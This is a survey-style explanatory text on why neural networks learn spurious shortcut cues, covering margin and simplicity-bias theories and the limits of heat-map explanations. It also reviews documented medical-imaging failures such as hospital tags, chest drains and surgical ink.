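*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proves a result of this kind for a linear model with many noise inputs. The proof assumes that the intended cue is noisy, the proxy is almost free of noise, and fewer than one training example in 2,000 is an exception. A model that relies on the intended cue must then memorise the many examples where noise makes that cue misleading, while a model that relies on the proxy must memorise only the exceptions. If there are enough noise inputs to make memorising possible, the maximum-margin rule gets at least two thirds of its worst group wrong. A model with no noise inputs, trained with extra weight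 on the exceptions, gets less than a quarter of its worst group wrong.

The researchers also varied the size of real models while giving each combination of label and cue equal total weight in training. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training picture had worst-group errors above 60%, though their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, a small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models that fitted every training picture had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. The larger models classified the exceptions perfectly in training, evidently by memorising them. Without the extra weight on rare groups, worst-group error was high at every size, so using a small model is not enough to prevent the problem.

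In this theory, larger models do worse on the rare groups only when both the proxy and the noise are present. When Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the proxy with noise in artificial data, larger models no longer did worse on those groups.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that a model can favour the proxy even when the intended cue is free of noise and the model is not oversized. Their main experiment resembles the worked example. They gave a linear model a perfect intended cue of size 1, a proxy of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. They trained it on 1,000 examples, more than three times the number of its weights. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing, on test data where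 the proxy agreed with the label only 10% of the time. They prove that the maximum-margin rule relies more on the proxy than on the intended cue if the exceptions are few, the proxy is large and there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions. A model can therefore memorise its exceptions even when it has far fewer weights than examples.

Nagarajan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a property of real pictures, without assuming separate noise inputs. They found that fitting a larger set of digits or photographs takes larger weights. With the intended cue alone, fitting the few pictures where the proxy fails therefore takes much smaller weights than fitting the whole set. They call this difference a geometric skew. The solution with the smallest weights uses the proxy for most pictures and just enough of the intended cue to fit the exceptions. They don't explain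 why the weights grow, though they suspect that larger sets contain more unusual pictures.

These arguments are relevant to the 2018 captioning study, where rebalancing the data by repeating pictures of women barely reduced the errors. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues point out that giving some examples more weight does not change the maximum-margin rule, because the rule has to fit every example anyway. However, the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows that repeating pictures can change what a network learns in a limited training run. Whether repetition helps must therefore depend partly on how close training is to its end point. The theory also assumes that the model classifies every training example correctly, which a captioner might not do.

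### Why one cue is easier than another

In the worked example, the proxy was five times as large by assumption. Theories differ on what makes a cue easy for a real network.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a cue's simplicity by the boundary needed to separate the classes. A cue is simple if a single cut separates them, and more complex if the classes alternate in bands, which takes several cuts. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, given one cue of each type, soon learns to classify almost perfectly while relying nearly exclusively on the simple cue. The proof covers the case where the complex cue has three bands, with a particular loss function and small random initial weights.

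Shah and colleagues found an extreme preference for the easier cue. They joined pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared above a car and a 1 above a truck. Four widely used image networks learned to separate the two classes, but swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers. One of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use, so it was capable of learning the harder cue.

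The preference could also lower the ordinary test score. When the simple cue was 95% accurate and many complex cues were 100% accurate, fully connected networks still used only the simple one and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue, the networks scored 100%. This is stronger evidence of a preference than the coloured-digit results, because the colour in those images predicted the label better than the digit did.

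This definition is hard to apply to a photograph, since nobody knows how many cuts it takes to separate men from women or waterbirds from landbirds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work lacked a general definition of a "feature", so it relied on partly artificial datasets. They offer a definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

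Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. To measure the effect of availability, they compare how much a trained model relies on the proxy with how much the statistically best classifier does. The best classifier may itself use the proxy somewhat, so they count only the trained model's excess reliance as shortcut bias.

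One of their experiments used images of a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour gave a clue to the label. When both clues were 90% reliable, a ResNet-18 network relied more on the larger object. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network favoured it even if its clue was less reliable. Size could therefore help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does. It gives less reason to expect a network to use a laptop, which is often smaller than the person behind it.

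Hermann and colleagues also trained the network on Waterbirds while varying how well the background predicted the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for the best classifier. Accuracy recovered when they made the bird larger, covered parts of the background or removed the background's colour. These changes to the images affect only how easily the network can extract a cue, so they are good evidence that availability matters in photographs.

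The mathematical explanation is weaker than the experiments. It treats a very wide network as a simpler model whose internal features stay fixed during training, and approximates its behaviour with a quadratic formula. Under these assumptions, a linear network has no bias towards the more available cue, but a network with standard ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, does. However, the bias appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity studied. The proof establishes the direction of the bias but little about its size.

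### How one cue can block another

Once a network classifies a picture correctly with high confidence, that picture hardly influences its weights any more. In the worked example, the influence of an ordinary picture fell from 0.5 to about 0.00003 in one step. After that, the network could learn about the intended cue almost only from the exceptions, the pictures in which the proxy disagreed with the label. If there had been no exceptions, the proxy would have contributed 25 times as much as the intended cue however long the training lasted.

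Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this effect gradient starvation and used the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. In their later paper, Pezeshki and colleagues define it more exactly, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens under the cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and are slightly linked in the training examples. Like Hermann and colleagues, they assume that the network's internal features hardly change during training.

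Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar effect that psychologists have found in animals. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a new signal predicts the food equally well.

If confident answers stop the learning, a penalty on confidence should restart it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on the coloured digits with a penalty proportional to the square of the score. Accuracy on the test with reversed colours rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still used colour. On test images with colour but no digit, it was wrong as often as a network trained without the penalty, though less confident. When a digit was present, it usually decided the answer. This fits the theory well, which attributes the errors to the network's failure to learn the digits and not to its having learned the colours. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty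 with access to the test data, so the gain is probably overstated.

### Where the accounts disagree

Shah and colleagues describe networks that have a small margin because they rely on one simple cue, whereas Sagawa, Puli and their colleagues attribute this reliance to the pursuit of a large margin. The two claims use different measures of distance. Shah and colleagues measure how far the input must change before the prediction changes. Pezeshki and colleagues explain that a network can have the largest possible margin in its internal features and still have a small margin in the input.

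Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only the beginning of training and can't explain why a network fails to learn a better cue later. In their example, both cues are equally simple, so simplicity can't explain a preference for one over the other.

LaBonte and Muthukumar partly answer the objection in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). In their task, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone, but a third input usually matches the label. They analyse ordinary training of a two-layer network and allow its internal features to change. The network learns the third input first, at an exponential rate, which suppresses learning of the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input matches the label and zero on those where it does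 not. This happens with enough data to learn the real rule if the third input were absent.

However, the proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule too, in a separate set of units, without forgetting the proxy. The constant-share case is the relevant one for a proxy like a laptop, which has many exceptions.

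The accounts also conflict over linear models. Hermann and colleagues find them almost unbiased, but Puli and colleagues trained one that did worse than guessing. This is probably because Hermann and colleagues gave their models two overlapping cues and no separate noise inputs, so the models had little they could use to memorise examples. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) raises a different problem for Hermann and colleagues' scheme. Its measure of availability is higher when a cue agrees more often with the label, so predictivity and availability may be hard to separate once a model has been trained.

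More data should help according to some of these theories, but Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it can also do harm. They treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule $p$ has a fixed cost $L(p)$, the number of bits needed to write it down, and a cost $D(p)$ for every example because its predictions are imperfect. With $N$ examples, the learner picks the rule with the lowest total,

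$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to write down and uses 0.3 extra bits per picture, while a rule based on the bird takes 1,000 bits and uses no extra bits. The background rule needs fewer bits in total up to 3,000 pictures, and the bird rule needs fewer beyond that. But if some birds are hard to make out, a more complicated rule might also identify where each picture was taken and use the local proportions of birds. It would predict slightly better than the bird rule, and with enough pictures it would need the fewest bits in total, even though it would fail in a new place.

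Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on coloured digits that also carried faint patterns identifying their source. They report that the networks switched from one cue to another, as predicted. This suggests that training a captioning model on a larger collection of ordinary photographs could end one kind of reliance on context and encourage another.

### What the tests on real networks can settle

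Several of these theories predict that the same remedy will work. Puli and colleagues recommend losses that keep the margin similar on all training examples, because a model that relies on a proxy has larger margins on ordinary pictures than on exceptions. One such loss is the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from gradient starvation. In Puli and colleagues' trials, it raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA. This result supports both explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them. Puli and colleagues separately argue against gradient starvation as a general account, because the penalty also works in their linear example, where an assumption of the earlier proof does not hold.

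The gains are hard to compare because the baselines differ. Pezeshki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 40.4% for ordinary training on CelebA and 83.2% with a version of their penalty tuned separately for each class. Puli and colleagues got 72.8% from ordinary training by carefully choosing the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, and found that these choices alone could change the result by more than 20 points. They suggest that such settings keep margins from growing. That would support their theory, but they infer it from loss curves and did not isolate the effect.

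Natural photographs are also likely to contain more than one proxy, but most of the proofs allow for only one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes this problem in Waterbirds, where the larger number of landbirds acted as a second shortcut alongside the background. The paper's measure of availability detected the cue the network learned quickly but missed the one it learned later.

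## Heat maps and other tests of which cue a model used

Theory can explain why training favours an easy cue, but not which cue produced a particular caption. Hendricks and colleagues used heat maps to identify the cue, so their explanation of the laptop photograph depends on what heat maps can show.

### Three ways to draw a heat map

Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works from a network's feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid that records how strongly one learned visual pattern registers at each position in the picture. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, whose maps respond to complex things such as parts of objects but still keep track of position. It has four steps:

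1. Run the picture through the network and choose an output $y$, such as the log probability of the word "man".
2. For every cell of every feature map $A^k$, calculate the gradient, which is how fast $y$ would rise if that cell became more active.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map to get a single weight for it, $\alpha_k$.
4. Add up the maps using these weights, and replace negative totals with zero (the ReLU operation).

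$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heat map} = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

The last step, which sets negative scores to zero, can hide the woman's effect on the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one feature map responds to keyboards and has a weight of 0.4 for "man", while another responds to long hair and has a weight of −0.5. If the keyboard map has an activity of 5 over the laptop, that region scores 2. If the hair map has an activity of 6 over the woman's head, that region scores −3, which becomes zero. The heat map for "man" then shows the laptop and nothing on the woman, although her hair counted against "man". A peak on the laptop therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored the person.

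Occlusion is more direct because it changes the picture. Hendricks and colleagues covered one square of 32 × 32 pixels at a time and recorded how improbable the gender word became, as $-\log p$. The highest point on the map is the square that lowers the word's probability most when covered.

Grad-CAM and occlusion often disagree. Selvaraju and colleagues compared them on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked the regions identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. They present this as evidence for Grad-CAM because most rival methods agreed with occlusion even less, but the correlation is weak for two methods that are supposed to measure the same thing.

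LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", hides many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the picture into patches of similar pixels and make many copies of it, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. The model under study gives a probability for each copy. LIME then fits a simple formula that predicts these probabilities by adding up one weight $w_i$ for each visible patch. It chooses the weights to minimise

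$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Bigl(f(z) - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's probability for copy $z$, $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is not, and $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights.

Adding up weights works badly when patches contain overlapping information. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gives the example of a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. LIME gave two neighbouring patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first patch visible, the probability was 77%, and uncovering the second added 4 points, far less than its weight suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that because a sepia tone covers the whole image, no selection of patches can explain why a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro".

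### Snow behind the wolves, a tag on the horses

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from the classifier, which labeled animals as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

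This is decent evidence that people can use an accurate explanation. But the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and the cue was so obvious that nearly half the students had already suspected it.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a cue that nobody had planted. They compared a neural network with an older kind of program, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. On horses the two had almost the same average precision, 81.6% and 80.5%. The researchers made heat maps for both using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The network's map marked the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map marked the lower left corner,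 where a tag gave the photograph's source.

About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed it from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the image a horse. These edits are convincing evidence for what the heat map had only suggested, that the older classifier relied on the tag. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output.

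Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a network that they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from a search engine. The maps marked faces and hair, but not which property of those regions mattered, which could have been age or glasses. The errors were more informative, because the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%. A peak on the face would have counted as a success in the captioning study, but here it exposed a shortcut, because the network was using the face as a proxy for the person's job.

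### Maps that survive random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps each time. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so a map that explains its predictions should change drastically. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces only positive influences back to the pixels, hardly changed, and neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines that method with Grad-CAM. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to these maps.

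Plain Grad-CAM passed, which supports the captioning study's use of it. But on Inception v3, the image network in Hendricks and colleagues' captioner, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least by one measure of visual similarity. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the model, so the map could still mark the wrong cue.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the failures as well, arguing that the outcome depends on the task. When each test picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked that object, and its maps looked different from a random network's. A picture of a woman beside a laptop is more like these test pictures than like a photograph of a single bird.

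Newer models that combine pictures and text have brought the problem back. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models of the same design to answer questions about grids of coloured shapes, such as whether any red circle is to the left of a blue pentagon. In one training set, some red circles were in the wrong place, so the model had to check their position. In the other, every red circle was in the right place, so the model could ignore "left of" and look only for red circles. Widely used explanation methods failed to distinguish the two models.

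### When nobody suspects the cue

A developer checking a new model usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, reproduced this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They tied one class to a planted cue, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They called a model flawed if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the cues.

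They tested four heat map methods, though not Grad-CAM, and scored the visual similarity between maps, with 1 meaning identical. When hand X-rays had the tag, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. The normal model's maps should have ignored the tag but still scored 0.46 to 0.61, and for dogs they scored 0.73 to 0.81. Someone looking at those maps could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. Likewise, a heat map could highlight a laptop that a captioning model didn't rely on. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

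The researchers compared the flawed model's maps with the normal model's on X-rays without the tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity was below 0.4, which is weak by the paper's scale, so the flaw did alter the maps. This is little help to a developer, who has no normal model for comparison and can't see a tag highlighted in an X-ray that has none. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic that some methods can expose unsuspected cues, but it too compares models trained with and without the shortcut.

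Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. Without explanations, the median rating for a flawed model was 4. With explanations but no warning about possible shortcuts, it was 3, the middle of the scale, whichever explanation method people saw. Among people who had been warned, only those using TCAV rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, so the user has to think of the concept first.

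### Changing one cue at a time

A better test is to remove the laptop and leave the woman unchanged, the same kind of edit that worked for the horse tag. The reverse edit would add a laptop to a picture of a woman whom the captioner described correctly. If the caption switches between "man" and "woman" when only the laptop changes, the laptop made the difference in that picture, whatever a heat map shows.

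It is difficult to remove a cue while keeping everything else the same. A source tag sits in a corner and covers nothing important, but a laptop may hide the woman's hands and part of her body, so removing it means inventing what was behind it. A grey patch in its place would keep the outline of a laptop. Sokol and Flach found that the choice of fill can change the prediction. They hid everything in the dog photograph except one patch. When they filled each hidden patch with its own average colour, the network's top prediction was still "Eskimo dog", but when they used black, it became "Siberian husky", at 59%. Average colours preserve the edges between objects and barely alter areas that are already uniform, such as snow.

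One way around this is to put the same damage in both versions, as Xiao and colleagues did when they swapped backgrounds in ImageNet. To test the captioner, one could paste a different laptop into one copy of the photo and a book of the same size into another. The seams would be similar, so they would be unlikely to cause any difference in the gender word.

A negative result would still be hard to interpret, because the desk and the chair would remain as cues. Testing their influence means removing the objects together as well as one at a time, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objects.

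### Automated searches

An edit can test only a cue that somebody has thought of. To find others, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, a program that groups a model's similar heat maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. It found four groups for the older horse classifier: one for the horse and rider, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for the tag, in upright and in wide pictures. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the maps by hand. They had made the pictures square by repeating the border pixels, which usually added plain blue bands to aeroplane pictures. The network was using these bands to recognise aeroplanes, and its output changed strongly when the researchers padded the pictures differently.

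Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for associations without heat maps. Their program examines vision-language models that rank pictures by how well they match a text query. A captioning model first describes every picture in a collection, and a language model extracts terms from the captions, such as "smiling" or "brick wall". The program merges terms with the same meaning. It then compares how often each term $e$ occurs in the top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection:

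$$\Delta(e) = \text{share of top pictures with } e \;-\; \text{share of all pictures with } e.$$

To filter out chance differences, it recalculates $\Delta$ on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and keeps the terms whose 95% interval excludes zero.

One collection contained only faces, so every picture fitted the query "person". Yet when a model called AIMv2 ranked the pictures for that query, "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common among the top pictures than in the whole collection, "Asian man" 16.9 points and "smiling" 12.3 points. The model also favoured smiling faces for the query "good".

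In the most convincing of several checks, Parent and colleagues took photographs of televisions and turned a random half of them grey. When they asked a CLIP model for "expensive", none of its top 20 pictures was grey. Because the grey pictures were chosen at random, no other difference between the pictures plausibly explains this result. After the researchers removed the black-and-white component from the numerical form of the query, grey pictures appeared among the top results about as often as in the whole set.

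They also repeated the "person" query on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction, though some nearly disappeared ("shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4). A check on Waterbirds provides weaker evidence. The program extracted terms such as "ocean" and "forest" from the pictures, which shows that the captions mention backgrounds but not that a model links those backgrounds to the type of bird.

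The search can find only what a caption mentions. It may find a blurred background, which the heat maps missed and one of the paper's sample captions mentions, but it can't find invisible traces such as file compression. Parent and colleagues also leave it to people to judge whether an association is harmful.

A captioning model makes mistakes of its own, and Parent and colleagues prove that these needn't reverse a finding. If the captioner mentions a term in a fraction $\alpha$ of the pictures where it belongs and a fraction $\beta$ of those where it doesn't, the expected difference is

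$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

which has the right sign whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. The proof assumes that both error rates are the same in the top pictures as in the rest, and a captioner that infers gender from objects would break this assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people are women both in the whole collection and in the top pictures for "office work". If the captioner calls 10% of the women "man" overall but 30% of those in the top pictures, where laptops are common, then "man" will appear in 55% of all captions and 65% of the top ones. The program would report a 10-point association with men in the model under test, when the only error was in the captions.

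## Failures observed outside the laboratory

Pictures that hospitals and ecologists collect for their own purposes sometimes contain cues that happen to predict the label. Nobody planted these cues, so researchers had to work out after training what a model had used.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, according to labels that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.

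On new X-rays from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, the network had an AUC of 0.931 (guessing would give 0.5). On X-rays from a third system, Indiana University's, its AUC was 0.815.

The network's score of 0.931 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test was inflated. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have scored 0.861 on the same test. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital couldn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did about as well in Indiana as at either of these hospitals, so the drop from 0.931 was mostly due to the combined test overstating its ability.

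A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. But the network could also identify the hospital without the token. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

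The problem remains when a network is trained at a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%).

Zech and colleagues tested whether the model relied on the hospital because pneumonia rates differed between the two hospital systems. They selected five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the systems.

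| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on the ordinary test. When pneumonia rates were equal across hospitals, the gap between the two tests nearly disappeared. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a proxy for pneumonia. The evidence that they became worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed it and each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09.

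### COVID-19 detectors

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers built thousands of programs to detect COVID-19 in chest images, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Many developers took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the disease perfectly, much as location predicted the label in the pictures of stars and moons.

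DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. They had to rebuild the models because developers had published instructions for making them instead of the trained models. The positive cases came from a popular collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negative cases came from NIH. The models did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first dataset, although the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

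DeGrave and colleagues tested several other possible causes of the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19 in it. This test addressed the possibility that the images in scientific papers might have shown clearer signs of disease than those of Spanish patients who had merely tested positive.

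Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays, and in others the corners or the letters that indicate left and right. The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. When the researchers instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. This test covered only one pair of X-rays, but it showed that the letters alone could have an enormous influence.

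The models may also have used real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a different kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, and it changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, along with the letters and borders of the images.

Testing at a new hospital can also fail to reveal a shortcut. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a COVID-19 model that relied on either could keep some of its accuracy when tested on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from detecting the disease. This estimate is rough because they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance depended on such cues.

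The models probably harmed few patients, if any. In an article by the three researchers' computer science school, the Allen School (2021), DeGrave called clinical use "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Chest drains and surgical ink

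A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on the NIH X-rays to detect 14 conditions, including pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had one.

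Four out of five of the chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung also showed a drain, which is used to treat the condition. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 matched published results and obscured this gap. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the drain. Doctors are less likely to drain a small collapse, so the cases without drains were probably harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more accurate when a drain was present. They did not edit a drain out of a picture to see whether the diagnosis changed.

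*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence that drains matter. Earlier studies had found that models detect collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other. In CheXpert, a large set of X-rays from Stanford, the proportion of patients with drains also differs by sex. Models trained and tested on the natural mix of patients performed clearly differently for men and women. Once the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that drains can account for most of a performance gap between the sexes.

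Testing the model at another hospital might not reveal this shortcut. As Zech and colleagues point out, drains appear alongside collapsed lungs at any hospital that treats patients with them, so a model could do well at many hospitals and still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

Surgical ink is a similar cue in photographs of skin. Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink, and a model may learn to associate the ink with cancer. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested this on a network approved for sale in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink.

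| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Benign moles correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% |
| With ink, cropped | 100% | 97.2% |

Ink increased false alarms from 17 to 58. Each mole was compared with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the increase. The ideal test for the laptop photograph would change only the laptop, and this comparison is close to that.

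The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the scores of benign moles and melanomas alike, which left much of their ranking intact. In a clinic where only some moles have ink, the ranking could suffer more, because a marked benign mole might score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

It is less clear where the network learned the association. The researchers suggest that ink may have been more common in the training pictures of melanomas. Cropping also gave better results than leaving the moles unmarked. The surrounding skin may have contained other misleading cues, or the network may work better when the mole fills more of the picture.

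### Race, sex and age in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. The networks, trained to predict patients' self-reported race, had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including some from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They also did well on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

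The researchers tried to find the cue that networks used to predict race from X-rays, but failed. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached no more than 0.65. Removing information about bone density hardly affected the networks' performance. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. They could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that people could no longer make out any anatomy.

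*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but they predicted race less well, and the race predictions did not transfer reliably. Those predictions seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. This doesn't contradict the X-ray results, since X-rays and ultrasound videos may contain different information, but it is a reason not to assume that every medical image reveals race.

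These experiments, like the audit that predicted gender with the person covered, do not show whether a model trained for another task, here detecting disease, uses the information. To investigate that question, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital (*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, 2024). They used six training methods, some designed to remove demographic information or give more weight to small groups.

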